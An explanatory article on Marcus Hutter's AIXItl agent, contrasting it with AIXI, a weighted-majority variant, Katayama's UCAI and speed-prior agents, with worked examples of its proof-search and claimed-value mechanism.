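# AIXItl: a time- and length-bounded universal agent built by proof search

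## What problem was AIXItl meant to solve?

AIXItl is an algorithm for a general-purpose agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. It searches for proofs that short programs never overestimate their expected reward, runs every program for which it finds a proof, and in each round takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

Hutter meant AIXI as a mathematical definition of the best possible behaviour in an unknown environment, but no computer can run it. He meant AIXItl as a version that a computer could run in principle, with limits on computing time (t) and program length (l). Both first appeared in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), which uses "credit" for reward and AIξ^tl for AIXItl. A shorter report, Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic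 Probability* (2000), followed in December. Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) is the book-length treatment. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) is a gentler account, dated January 2003 and published as a book chapter in 2007. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a textbook that teaches the prerequisites and covers the two decades of work since the 2005 book.

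### Agents and environments as programs

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. In each cycle, an agent takes an action and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A robot's action might be a limb movement, and its observation a camera image. A chess-playing agent might receive a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can.

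Hutter models both the agent and its environment as programs. A policy program p reads the history and outputs the next action, and an environment program q reads the actions and outputs observations and rewards. They act like two machines joined by two tapes. In each cycle, p writes an action on one tape, q reads it and writes an observation and a reward on the other, and p reads those before choosing again. Each machine also has a private work tape. Neither can read ahead, so an environment can respond to past actions but not future ones. Together, p and q determine the whole history. A noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones, so Hutter represents chance as uncertainty about which q the agent is facing.

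Hutter does not assume that situations recur or that the current observation reveals everything relevant, though many reinforcement learning methods rely on one or the other. He considers an agent whose inputs and outputs are about 2^16 bits each cycle, roughly the size of a video image, and whose life lasts up to 2^32 cycles. There are then around 2^65536 possible combinations of input and output. The agent almost never meets the same situation twice and cannot try every action, so it must learn from its history as a whole.

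Hutter restricts the problem to finite sets of actions and observations, rewards between zero and a fixed maximum, and an agent that looks ahead only as far as a horizon, the last cycle whose reward it counts. The choice of horizon can greatly affect how well the agent performs. An agent that counts only the next move's reward will play chess badly, because the reward for winning comes many moves later.

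The problem is hard when the agent does not know q. If it knew q, it could in theory work out the total reward of every way to behave up to a finite horizon, since there are finitely many, and choose the best.

### The universal mixture and the value of a policy

Hutter handled the unknown environment with an idea from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method of prediction that favours explanations with short programs. The universal mixture, written ξ (xi), gives every environment program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor that favours simple environments without ruling out any that a program can generate.

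The agent learns by elimination. If q, given the actions taken so far, would have produced observations or rewards different from the ones that actually arrived, q drops out. The programs that remain are consistent with the history, and they define the value of a policy program p:

V(p) = the sum, over all environment programs q consistent with the history, of 2^(−length of q) × (the reward p collects in q from now to the horizon)

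Suppose, as a toy example, that only two environment programs remain, that three cycles are left, and that the agent can go left or right. The first program is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for each left move. The second is 5 bits long and gives a reward of 2 for each right move. A policy of always going left gets 3 in the first environment and nothing in the second, so its value is 3/8, or 0.375. Always going right gets nothing in the first and 6 in the second, for a value of 6/32, or about 0.19. A third policy goes left once and switches to right if it gets no reward. It gets 3 in the first environment and 4 in the second, so its value is 3/8 + 4/32 = 0.5, the highest of any policy here. The formula therefore assigns a higher value to learning from experience, without a separate learning rule.

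To get an expected reward in the ordinary sense, one would divide the 0.5 by the total weight of the surviving programs, here 5/32, which gives 3.2. Hutter leaves this division out of the construction of AIXItl. The divisor is the same for every policy, so omitting it doesn't change which policy ranks highest. Omitting it also has a technical advantage that the next part of the explanation depends on.

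Below, V is the "true value" of a policy program, as opposed to any estimate of it. This value is relative to ξ, so a policy with a high true value does well on average over the environments to which ξ assigns high probability, but may still do badly in the agent's actual environment.

### AIXI

In every cycle, AIXI uses the history so far to find the policy program with the highest true value, then takes the action that program recommends. Equivalently, AIXI builds a tree of possible futures out to the horizon, alternating between maximising over its own possible actions and averaging over the environment's possible responses. The only things to tune are the horizon and the reference computer used to measure program length.

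The use of ξ is supported by Solomonoff's proof that predictions made with this universal mixture converge to the correct probabilities whenever some program can compute those probabilities, and that the total expected squared error stays finite however long the sequence runs. Hutter extended the result to environments that react to actions. But he points out that the convergence holds along the history that actually unfolds, whereas choosing an action also requires predicting what would follow from the alternatives, including ones the agent never tries. So the theorem does not guarantee that AIXI will act like an agent that knows its environment. Hutter presented the "universal optimality" of AIXI as a claim he expected to hold, and gave arguments for it. A weaker statement holds by construction: if one policy ranks at or above another whenever its true value is at least as high in every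 cycle and after every history, then AIXI ranks at the top.

None of this takes computing time into account. Hutter illustrates the point with RSA, an encryption method whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. To decrypt a message from the public key, one finds the key's two prime factors and then applies a standard formula. AIXI can learn a rule this short from little experience, so decryption is "easy" for AIXI, however long the factoring takes. Hutter regards this separation of learning speed from computing speed as one of the insights that made the theory possible, and AIXItl is his attempt to bring computing time back in.

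### Why no computer can run AIXI

The sum that defines V runs over infinitely many environment programs. An infinite sum can often be approximated by its largest terms, but a more serious problem is that some programs print a few outputs and then run forever without printing another. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next output will ever come. An agent that waits for all the programs may therefore wait forever, but if it stops waiting, it may discard a program that matters.

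A computer can approximate the value from below. Take a policy p and three environment programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits, with weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Suppose each program matches the history and gives p a total reward of 1 if it finishes its outputs up to the horizon. The computer runs all three side by side. After a hundred steps, the 2-bit program has finished and the running total is 0.25. After ten thousand steps, the 5-bit program has also finished and the total is 0.28125, but the 3-bit program is still running. The true value is 0.40625 if that program ever finishes and 0.28125 if it doesn't, and no one can tell which from the running total.

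Such a quantity is lower semicomputable, or "enumerable" in Hutter's terminology. An algorithm can approximate it from below as closely as one likes, given enough time, but cannot determine how close the approximation is. The example also shows why Hutter needs nonnegative rewards. With them, a program that finishes late can never lower the total, so every running total is a lower bound on V. Dividing by the weight of the surviving programs would remove this guarantee, because that weight also rises as more programs finish, so the quotient could fall.

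Lower bounds are not enough to run AIXI, because it has to compare policies. At any moment, one action may have the highest bound only because the environment programs that favour another action are slow. A computer can keep outputting the action with the highest current bound, and Hutter describes a sequence of trial outputs that eventually converges on AIXI's action, though "one can never be sure" that it has already done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later qualified this claim, partly because it is hard to determine whether two actions tie exactly. The convergence is also extremely slow, and Hutter considered it to be of no direct practical use.

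### Formal proofs

Nobody can compute V in general, but one can sometimes establish a lower bound on it. Running a policy program a few times would not do this reliably, because a test covers only the histories that came up in it. AIXItl relies on proofs because a proof can cover every possible history at once.

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in a precise logical language. Each formula is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule of inference. The most familiar rule lets us derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B". With this rule, we can derive "every value is at least zero" from "every reward is at least zero" and "if every reward is at least zero, then every value is at least zero". The language can also describe computer programs, so a formula can state, for example, that two programs give the same output on every input.

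Checking such a list is mechanical. For each formula, the checker looks for a match among the axioms and, if there is none, for earlier formulas from which it follows. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, calculates that the total time grows as the square of the proof's length, because the number of formulas is at most proportional to that length and checking each one takes time roughly proportional to it.

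Finding a proof by blind search takes far more steps than checking one. The search checks every string of symbols up to a length limit. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) binary strings of length n or less, and for n = 100 that bound is about 2.5 × 10^30, while checking one string takes on the order of 10,000 steps. Hutter refers to this gap when he remarks that a certain number of steps suffices "to write down (not to invent!)" a proof. Blind search is still guaranteed to end, and to find a proof of the statement if one exists within the length limit.

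### The goal Hutter set in 2000

Hutter assumed that some program, running on a sufficiently powerful ordinary computer, can behave intelligently while using only a reasonable amount of time, t, per cycle. He called this assumption the very basis of AI. He asked whether one could construct, without knowing that program in advance, an agent at least as good as every program that uses at most time t per cycle. He did not try to define "reasonable" or "intelligent".

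The ideal result would be an agent that uses at most time t per cycle and is at least as good as every agent using time t. Hutter wrote that such an agent would achieve the final goal of AI, if AI is possible at all. But he thought it might not exist, though he did not prove this. He based his doubt on an analogy with the universal mixture, which covers every computable environment but is not itself computable. No computable probability distribution can cover all the computable ones in the same way, and an agent that matches every agent using time t may likewise need more than t.

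So Hutter settled for an agent that uses time c times t per cycle, where the constant c does not depend on t. The simplest such agent runs every program of length l or less for t steps in each cycle and uses the best output. There are about 2^l such programs, so c is about 2^l. Hutter compares the idea to monkeys typing at random until one of them produces Shakespeare. Variants of it were already common in theoretical computer science. A well-known example is Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel until one gives a checkable solution. The agent is very slow, since c is about a million for programs of 20 bits and about 10^30 for programs of 100 bits. But nobody has to discover the intelligent program, because the agent will run it if one exists within the limits.

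The agent still needs a way to tell which of the 2^l proposed actions is best. The natural measure is the true value V of the program behind each action, but no computer can calculate V, so the agent needs a substitute that it can compute within the time limit.

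## Why is it not enough to limit the environment models?

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter works through and then rejects an obvious substitute for the true value V, which is to discard environment programs that are too long or too slow and calculate the value exactly for the rest. Many later writers describe the resulting agent under the name AIXItl.

### The weighted-majority version

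Hutter keeps only the environment models that have length at most l and run in time at most t. A model here is a program ρ (rho) that calculates how probable a sequence of observations and rewards is, given the agent's actions. The bounded mixture is:

ξ_tl(history) = the sum, over all models ρ of length at most l and time at most t, of 2^(−length of ρ) × ρ(history)

There are about 2^l such models, so the sum is finite, and the time limit stops any model from running forever. The agent then plans as AIXI does, with ξ_tl in place of ξ. Hutter calls this approach "weighted majority" because the action depends on a weighted average over all the models.

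As the limits rise, ξ_tl approaches ξ. For fixed limits, the mixture gives any history at least 2^(−length of ρ) times the probability that a single model ρ gives it, because the other terms in the sum are never negative. So if the true environment is a 20-bit model within the limits, the mixture gives any history at least about a millionth of its true probability. ξ has the same property for all computable environments, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem depends on it. Hutter expected, by analogy with the unbounded case, that the bounded agent would outperform every planner that relies on just one of the bounded models.

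The true environment must lie within the limits or be close to one that does. In the earlier toy example, a 3-bit program rewards left moves and a 5-bit program rewards right moves. With l = 4, only the 3-bit program remains. If the 5-bit program is the true environment, the agent goes left, receives no reward, and has to eliminate its only model. Every policy then has a value of zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Hutter thought this assumption was reasonable for many problems of prediction, classification and function minimisation. He was less sure about strategic games, where the environment includes an opponent who may be hard to compute. He also gave the chemistry of biomolecules as an example of a physical environment that is hard to calculate.

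To find its action, the agent builds the tree of possible futures and evaluates the mixture along every branch. Let |Y| be the number of possible actions, |X| the number of possible percepts (an observation together with a reward), and h the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. Hutter calculates that, with some optimisation, the computing time per cycle is of the order of:

|Y|^h × |X|^h × 2^l × t

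Suppose there are 2 actions and 4 percepts, and the limits are l = 20 bits and t = 1,000 steps. If the agent looks 5 cycles ahead, the tree has 8^5 = 32,768 branches. Running about a million models for 1,000 steps each on every branch takes 3.4 × 10^13 steps, or about nine and a half hours per action on a computer that does a billion steps a second. Looking 10 cycles ahead takes about 36 years per action.

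### The chess objection

This result seems to have the form Hutter was looking for. A planner that already knew the right model and searched the same tree would need |Y|^h × |X|^h × t steps. The weighted-majority agent lacks that knowledge and takes 2^l times as long. In the 5-cycle example, the informed planner needs 33 million steps, or a thirtieth of a second.

Hutter objects that this informed planner is a poor standard of comparison. In chess, it corresponds to brute-force minimax, which examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so a computer examining a billion positions searches about three moves ahead for each side, which is usually too few to reach the reward for winning. Good chess programs skip unpromising lines, estimate how favourable an unfinished position is,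 and store positions they have already analysed. They are not brute-force planners, so the result does not show that the weighted-majority agent would match them, even with 2^l times as much computing time. Hutter concludes that the agent would be practically useless even if the factor of 2^l did not matter.

In a simpler game, two players start with 21 matches and take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last match wins. The game can unfold in 223,317 ways, and a brute-force planner works through all of them. A policy program can play just as well by dividing the number of matches by four and removing the remainder. With 40 matches there are more than 20 billion possible games, but the policy program still does only one division. The weighted-majority agent meets Hutter's goal of a computation time of c × t only when compared with planners that search the whole tree.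 Compared with a policy program that uses a shortcut, its computation time also depends on the size of the tree, which grows exponentially with the horizon.

The objection matters little when there is little to plan. When predicting the next bit of a sequence, the agent looks one cycle ahead and has two possible outputs, so calculating the best prediction from a model takes only about twice as long as running the model. Hutter notes that the comparison then covers every non-incremental prediction program of length at most l and time at most t/2. A program is non-incremental if it does not use anything stored from previous cycles to speed up the current one.

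Even that condition is restrictive. An incremental program that predicts whichever bit has been more common so far can keep a running count and update it in a few steps. A non-incremental version must recount the whole history every cycle, so with a limit of 1,000 steps it can read at most 1,000 bits of a history that may contain millions. A chess program that restarts its analysis after each move wastes work in the same way. Hutter suspected that all AI systems of practical interest are incremental.

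He put the limits on policy programs instead. A policy program may contain any shortcut that fits into l bits and may store information from one cycle to the next. AIXItl runs such programs directly and uses proofs to exclude those that might overestimate their value.

### Two agents under one name

The weighted-majority version limits the agent's hypotheses about the world. AIXItl limits the policies that the agent can follow, and leaves the hypotheses alone.

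| | Weighted-majority version | AIXItl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What l and t limit | Environment models | Policy programs |
| Environments that count towards a policy's value | Those within the limits | All environment programs, as in AIXI |
| How the agent finds its action | Brute-force planning to the horizon | Running every policy program that has passed the proof test |
| Computing time per cycle | (actions × percepts)^h × 2^l × t | 2^l × t, after a long proof search at the start |

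In the toy example, setting l = 4 in AIXItl would leave the 5-bit environment program in the definition of V. A policy that does well in that environment would still get credit for it, as long as the policy program was short enough and came with a suitable proof.

Many descriptions of AIXItl nevertheless fit the version that Hutter rejected. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that "only considers hypotheses of length l". *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey by Rathi (2022), also describes a limit on models of the environment, but gives the computing time as t × 2^l. That is the computing time of the proof-based agent, because the weighted-majority version also needs time to evaluate the tree. Even a later paper that Hutter co-wrote, *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal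 Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020), describes AIXItl in passing as AIXI with a length limit on the programs that represent the environment.

The notation probably contributed to the confusion. In the April 2000 paper, Hutter used AIξ^tl for the weighted-majority agent and, a few paragraphs later, for the proof-based agent that replaced it. The later chapter keeps AIξ^tl for the weighted-majority agent and calls the proof-based one AIXItl, but the change in name is easy to miss. The distinction between the two agents affects several arguments about AIXItl, including whether it can represent copies of itself.

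### Katayama's unlimited computable AI

The distinction also matters for judging a claim to have improved on AIXItl. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019; first released in 2018) presents a family of agents called Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), which consider environment models of every length and still compute their actions. Katayama lists three obstacles to this: environment programs can run forever, there are infinitely many of them, and the calculation uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits.

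Katayama avoids endless programs by choosing a language in which every program finishes, such as a suitable typed lambda calculus. Typed lambda calculi are minimal programming languages that assign a type to every expression, and in some versions the typing rules exclude the kinds of self-reference that would let a program run forever. No such language can express every computation that finishes, but a typed lambda calculus can simulate any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) for any fixed number of steps, so it covers every model that the weighted-majority version would allow.

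If every program is guaranteed to finish, having infinitely many of them is less of a problem. Suppose the total reward is at most 1 in any environment, and the programs examined so far have 99% of the total weight. They give one action a value of 0.60 and another a value of 0.55. The remaining programs can add at most 0.01 to either value, so the agent can stop and choose the first action. This reasoning fails for AIXI because a short program with a large weight may still be running.

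Katayama uses exact real arithmetic for the real numbers, representing each as an endless stream of digits that are calculated only when needed. Ordinary binary digits do not work well for this. When a computer adds 0.01010... and 0.00101..., the sum begins 0.01111..., but a carry from much further along could still change it to 0.10000..., so the computer may never be able to output the first digit after the point. Katayama therefore allows −1 as a digit alongside 0 and 1, so the computer can output a 1 immediately and correct it downwards later if necessary.

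With these tools, Katayama proves that the value of each action is computable to any desired precision. This is a stronger property than AIXI's values have, because each approximation has a known error bound. Choosing the best action can still fail when two actions have exactly the same value, since comparing two identical endless streams never finishes. Katayama removes such ties by reducing the weight of each environment program by a tiny random fraction, for instance a random number below 2^(−64). The proof uses the fact that, for each action, the language can express a world that gives the highest possible reward forever if the agent takes that action in the current cycle, and the lowest possible reward forever if it does not. The random part of that world's weight shifts the action's value relative to the others, so an exact tie has probability zero and UCAI can compute its action with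 probability 1.

### Is UCAI more powerful than AIXItl?

Katayama gives two reasons for the claim in the paper's title. UCAI's models are not restricted to Turing machines with a fixed time limit, and their programs can be any length. Both reasons concern models of the environment, and Katayama describes AIXItl as an agent that runs up to 2^l candidate environments for time t each, so the comparison is with the weighted-majority version. The claim is correct for that version, in the sense that UCAI considers every model it does and infinitely many more.

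The claim does not carry over to the proof-based AIXItl, whose values take account of environment programs of every length, including ones that no terminating language can express. However, AIXItl uses only provable lower bounds on those values, whereas UCAI can calculate its own values to any desired precision. Katayama does not compare UCAI with policy programs that run within time t, which are the programs Hutter's guarantee for AIXItl covers. UCAI also plans by searching the full tree of actions and percepts, so the chess objection still applies.

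Katayama's treatment of negative rewards shows the mismatch. Katayama drops Hutter's requirement that rewards be nonnegative, on the grounds that only AIXItl needs it. The proof-based agent does need it, because it depends on lower bounds that can only rise. But the agent Katayama calls AIXItl calculates a finite sum and could handle negative rewards without difficulty.

Katayama also argues that UCAI would do better under a deadline. It can examine short models first and ignore longer ones once the best action is clear, whereas the bounded agent gives every candidate its own time limit. This seems an advantage over the weighted-majority version, but Katayama acknowledges that the time saved is unpredictable, and gives no upper bound on the time UCAI needs for an action. Rathi accepts that UCAI may be stronger, but points out that its computing time still grows exponentially with the length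 of the models it has to consider.

### Penalising slow models

A fixed time limit treats a model that takes t steps as fully acceptable and one that takes t + 1 as worthless. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more gradual approach in 2002, called the speed prior, which reduces a program's weight according to how long it runs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant with a particularly simple rule:

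weight of a program = 2^(−length of the program) / (number of steps it takes to produce the data)

Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a weight of 2^(−20), while a 15-bit program that produces the same data in 16 steps has a weight of 2^(−19), twice as much. Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to one that counts the length twice.

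Nobody has to choose t in advance. Filan and colleagues contrast this with a method Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which fixes its limits beforehand and can fail on sequences that need more time. They prove that their variant learns to predict any sequence whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length). If the sequence is also deterministic, the number of mistakes grows only as the logarithm of its length.

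Calculating the weights is slow, however. It takes at most exponential time in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's version and at most doubly exponential time for the variant, and Filan and colleagues show that neither can be computed in polynomial time. They suppose that a polynomial-time method exists for the variant and use it to construct a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one predicted. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, but it should make few mistakes, because the sequence would also be computable in polynomial time.

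The speed prior also doesn't reduce the computation needed for planning. Catt and Hutter define AIXI-Spd, which is AIXI with a simplified speed prior in place of ξ. If every action and percept fits in n bits and the agent plans up to cycle m, they put its computing time on the order of |Y|^m × |X|^m × (nm)^4 × 2^(nm). With 2 actions, 4 percepts and 10 cycles, that is about 2 × 10^20 steps, ignoring constant factors. They also propose a quantum version, AIXIq, which would reduce the dependence on n but would still have to search the whole tree of actions and percepts.

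## How does AIXItl choose an action?

AIXItl chooses between complete policy programs instead of searching the tree of possible futures. In each cycle, it runs every policy program on a list. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own value, and AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. It compiles the list before the first cycle by searching for proofs that a program's estimates are never too high.

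### The best vote

AIXItl takes its action only from the program with the highest claim. Hutter calls this a "best vote", in contrast to the weighted majority of the version he rejected, where every environment model affects the action through an average. If a million programs output "left" with a claim of 0.4 each, and one program outputs "right" with a claim of 0.5, AIXItl goes right.

Evaluating a complete policy program takes less work than planning from scratch. A policy program p and an environment program q are both deterministic, so together they produce exactly one future. As long as q keeps responding, a single run is enough to measure the reward p collects in it. A planner that has no policy yet must search the whole tree of possible futures. Hutter's lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, present AIXItl as a way to approximate the value directly.

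The hard part is deciding which program is best. In the slides, one of the typing monkeys eventually writes an AI program, but "to pick the right monkey by hand is cheating", because the picker's intelligence would then be part of the result. An algorithm has to make the selection, and Hutter notes in the April 2000 paper that it must do so within a limited computing time.

Levin search avoids this difficulty because it is used for problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a program outputs two factors of a large number, one multiplication shows whether they are right. Actions have no comparable check, because whether a chess move or an investment is good depends on rewards that arrive later, in an environment the agent does not fully know.

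### Why AIXItl cannot rank programs by their true value

The ideal measure of a program's output is its true value V, but V is only lower semicomputable. Hutter also points out that V's definition has much the same structure as that of AIXI's action. Approximating V by brute force would take the same enormous computing times as approximating AIXI.

Replacing ξ with a bounded mixture does not help much. In the December 2000 paper, Hutter describes the resulting estimates as crude when the agent has only about 2^l × t steps to make them. He also requires the measure to converge to the true value as t and l grow, because AIXItl is supposed to approach AIXI. This requirement rules out many simpler substitutes.

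AIXItl cannjudge programs by their past rewards. It receives rewards only for the actions it takes, so it never learns what rewards it would have received by following the other programs.

Hutter makes the estimate part of the policy program. In each cycle, a program has t steps to output both an action and a number w, its claimed value. This applies the idea of the best vote a second time. Nobody knows a fast general method for choosing good actions, so AIXItl runs all short programs in case one of them contains such a method. The same programs may also contain a fast general method for estimating V, which nobody knows either. For example, a chess program can quickly evaluate an unfinished position, although its estimate is not on the scale of V.

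Hutter calls these "extended" programs. After a history of k − 1 cycles, an extended program has produced the output

p(history) = w_1 y_1 w_2 y_2 ... w_k y_k

where y_1 is its proposed action for the first cycle, w_1 is the value it claimed at that point, and so on up to the current cycle.

### Histories that a program did not produce

Only one program determines the action in each cycle, so most programs' proposals regularly differ from the action AIXItl takes. For example, a program might propose going left in the first cycle, but AIXItl might select another program that proposes going right. The first program must then propose its next action from a position it would never have reached.

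AIXI does not have this problem. Hutter could define it using only policy programs that agree with every action taken so far. This loses nothing, because for every program that disagrees with the past there is another that agrees with it and behaves identically from now on. The second program can contain a record of the past actions. But under AIXItl's length limit of l bits, that record may not fit. For example, recording a thousand arbitrary choices between two actions takes about a thousand bits, which is too long if l is 100.

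Hutter has AIXItl keep every program, even those that disagree with an action it took, because one of them may turn out to be the best later. If AIXItl dropped them, it would soon run out of programs. For example, if it started with 2^20 programs, about a million, and half of the remaining ones proposed the action it took in each cycle, only one would be left after 20 cycles.

This requires two changes. A policy program in AIXI needs only the percepts as input, because it can reconstruct its own earlier actions. In AIXItl, other programs may have chosen those actions, so the input has to include them too. The definition of V also has to cover such histories. V(p | history), the value of p after a given history, counts the rewards that follow if p chooses every action from that point up to the horizon. AIXItl may switch to another program one cycle later, which affects whether it earns the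 value claimed.

### The condition on claimed values

Without some restriction, the best vote would be worthless. A very short program could always go left and claim the highest reward that is possible at all, and it would win every cycle. Hutter excludes such programs with a condition he calls valid approximation:

VA(p) ≡ for all k, all histories h of k − 1 cycles, and all w_1 y_1 ... w_k y_k: p(h) = w_1 y_1 ... w_k y_k ⇒ w_k ≤ V(p | h)

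In words, the value that p claims is never greater than the value of letting p act from now on, whatever has happened so far and whichever programs chose the past actions. Hutter says that such a program "never overrates itself".

A program can satisfy VA(p) while choosing terrible actions, as long as its claimed values are low enough. A program that runs forever without printing anything also satisfies VA(p), because the condition applies only when p produces an output. AIXItl relies on the time limit to deal with programs that never respond.

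The condition sets only an upper limit on claims. A program that claims too much can be chosen over a better one, while claiming too little usually just makes a program less likely to be chosen. If every program on the list is a valid approximation, the winner's true value is at least as high as its own claim, and therefore at least as high as every other claim. Another program may still have a higher true value but have claimed less than the winner.

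Lower bounds can also be established by a finite calculation, because V is lower semicomputable. A tight upper bound would often require showing that programs still running will never finish, and no general method can do that.

### Why rewards must not be negative

AIXItl needs a claim that is always valid, for programs that run out of time or cannot justify a higher one. Hutter allows no negative rewards, so V is never below zero, and a claim of 0 is valid for every program after every history. With negative rewards, a claim of 0 would not always be valid, and running totals would no longer be lower bounds on V.

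Katayama describes the restriction as easy to amend. Adding a constant to every reward can make them all nonnegative. For example, if rewards run from −1 to 1, adding 1 to each is enough. Leike and Hutter note that such rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged if the environment is a true probability measure, meaning that the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to one. The universal mixture is not a measure in this sense because some environment programs stop responding, so this result does not cover it.

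Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose one environment program is left, with a weight of 1/2. It returns a reward of −1 for action 0, and for action 1 it runs forever without returning anything. Action 0 has a value of −0.5 and action 1 a value of 0, so action 1 ranks higher. If we add 2 to every reward, action 0 has a value of 0.5 and ranks higher, since action 1 still has a value of 0 because no reward ever arrives. Someone who shifts the rewards to suit AIXItl may therefore approximate a different ideal agent.

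Another possible remedy is to keep the negative rewards and use a lower safe claim. If no reward is below −1 and ten cycles remain, V cannot be below −10, since the weights of all environment programs add up to at most one. But to stay safe, a program that estimates V would have to deduct the largest possible loss for every environment program that is still running. Some of those will run forever, so part of this deduction would always remain and the estimates would never converge to V.

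### The algorithm

Besides the limits t and l, AIXItl has a limit l_P on the length of proofs. It also needs a formal system that can express statements about programs and about V. AIXI does not need one. Hutter sets out the algorithm in nine steps, of which AIXItl carries out the first four only once:

1. Write down every binary string of length l_P and check whether it encodes a formal proof of VA(p) for some program p. If it does, keep p.
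2. Discard every program longer than l.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If the program outputs its claim and its action within t steps in a given cycle, leave the output as it is. Otherwise stop the program, set its claim for that cycle to 0, and fill in an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every program on the history so far, and write the outputs on a separate tape that the environment does not read.
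6. Find the program with the highest claim.
7. Take the action that this program proposes.
8. Receive the next observation and reward from the environment.
9. Start the next cycle and return to step 5.

In step 1, AIXItl searches through proofs rather than programs. It generates every string of the right length, keeps the few that are correct proofs, and reads the program p off the statement each one proves. That statement contains the full text of p, so a proof is always longer than its program, and usually much longer. As a result, l_P adds the most computation of the three limits.

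AIXItl does all of this before it receives its first percept. It never has to repeat the search, because VA(p) covers every possible history. Any learning about the environment takes place inside the policy programs, which read the history and can change their actions and claims in response. To be a valid approximation, a program that keeps recommending the same action despite new evidence against it must lower its claim.

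According to the December 2000 paper, in step 5 AIXItl adds only the latest action and percept to each program's input and lets the program continue from where it stopped, so incremental programs can reuse their earlier work.

Step 6 avoids AIXI's difficulties with real numbers and exact ties. A claim is a number that a program has finished printing, so AIXItl only has to find the largest number in a finite list. If several programs tie, any fixed rule can break the tie. Hutter elsewhere suggests choosing the alphabetically first one.

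The timer in step 3 leaves a small gap, because AIXItl proves VA(p) for the program as written but runs a version that it may cut off. Suppose that two cycles remain, and that a program outputs a claim of 1 in the first because it will find a well-rewarded action in the second. The claim may be correct for the program as written and have a proof. But if finding that action takes more than t steps, AIXItl will stop the program and fill in an arbitrary action, which may earn nothing. Programs that always finish within t steps are unaffected, and Hutter's optimality theorem covers only those. One could close the gap by building the timer into each program first and then searching for a proof about the timed version.

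### An example with four programs

Suppose one cycle is left and two environment programs are consistent with the history. The first has weight 1/2 and gives reward 1 for action 0. The second has weight 1/4 and gives reward 4 for action 1. All other rewards are zero. A policy that plays action 0 has true value 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and a policy that plays action 1 has true value 1/4 × 4 = 1, so AIXI would play action 1.

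AIXItl has four candidates to consider:

| Program | Action | Claimed value | True value | Proof of VA? | Finishes within t? | Claim that AIXItl compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | No | Yes | None (excluded) |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | 0 |

AIXItl follows A and plays action 0, which has half the value of the alternative. The other three programs would have played the better action, but AIXItl does not select them, for a different reason in each case.

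B proposes the right action but claims a value of only 0. That claim is trivial to prove, since a claim of 0 is always valid, but it is too low to beat A. B could have won without computing its exact value, because any claim above 0.5 and up to 1 would have been both valid and high enough.

C claims three times its true value, so VA(C) is false, and proof search will never add C to the list unless the axioms imply something false. In this case AIXItl would have done better to follow C. But without a proof, it cannot distinguish C from a program that plays action 0 and claims 3.

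D has the right action, an accurate claim and a proof, but it is too slow, so the timer stops it and sets its claim to 0. If we raise t far enough for D to finish, its claim of 1 beats A's 0.5, and AIXItl switches to action 1. Raising l or l_P would not help D, although it might admit another program that reaches the same conclusion faster.

If A were not on the list, B and D would tie at 0, and AIXItl would choose between them arbitrarily. It could still take a bad action, because the action it fills in for D is also arbitrary. When no program can justify a positive claim in time, AIXItl has no basis for choosing an action.

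Hutter calls p "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′ if p's claimed value is at least as high as that of p′ in every cycle and after every history. This ranking can differ from a ranking by true value. In the example above, A ranks above B by claimed value but below it by true value. Two programs can also be incomparable, if each has the higher claimed value after some histories. For valid approximations, Hutter describes the order as reflecting both the quality of a program's outputs and its ability to justify them; B's outputs are good, but it justifies them poorly.

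### How a program can earn its proof

VA(p) is a demanding condition because it covers every history. With 2 actions and 4 percepts, there are more than a billion possible histories of ten cycles, so a proof that treated them one by one would be impractically long. Hutter describes a type of program that allows a much shorter proof. In every cycle, the program checks its own claim for the one history that has actually occurred. It outputs the claim if the check succeeds and 0 otherwise.

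To prove VA(p) for a program like this, one only needs to show from its text that every positive claim it outputs has passed the check. The proof doesn't require knowing anything about the histories the program will meet or how good its actions are. Hutter considers this easy, and he treats the cycle-by-cycle check as a special case of the proof in advance, so AIXItl does not need a separate rule for it.

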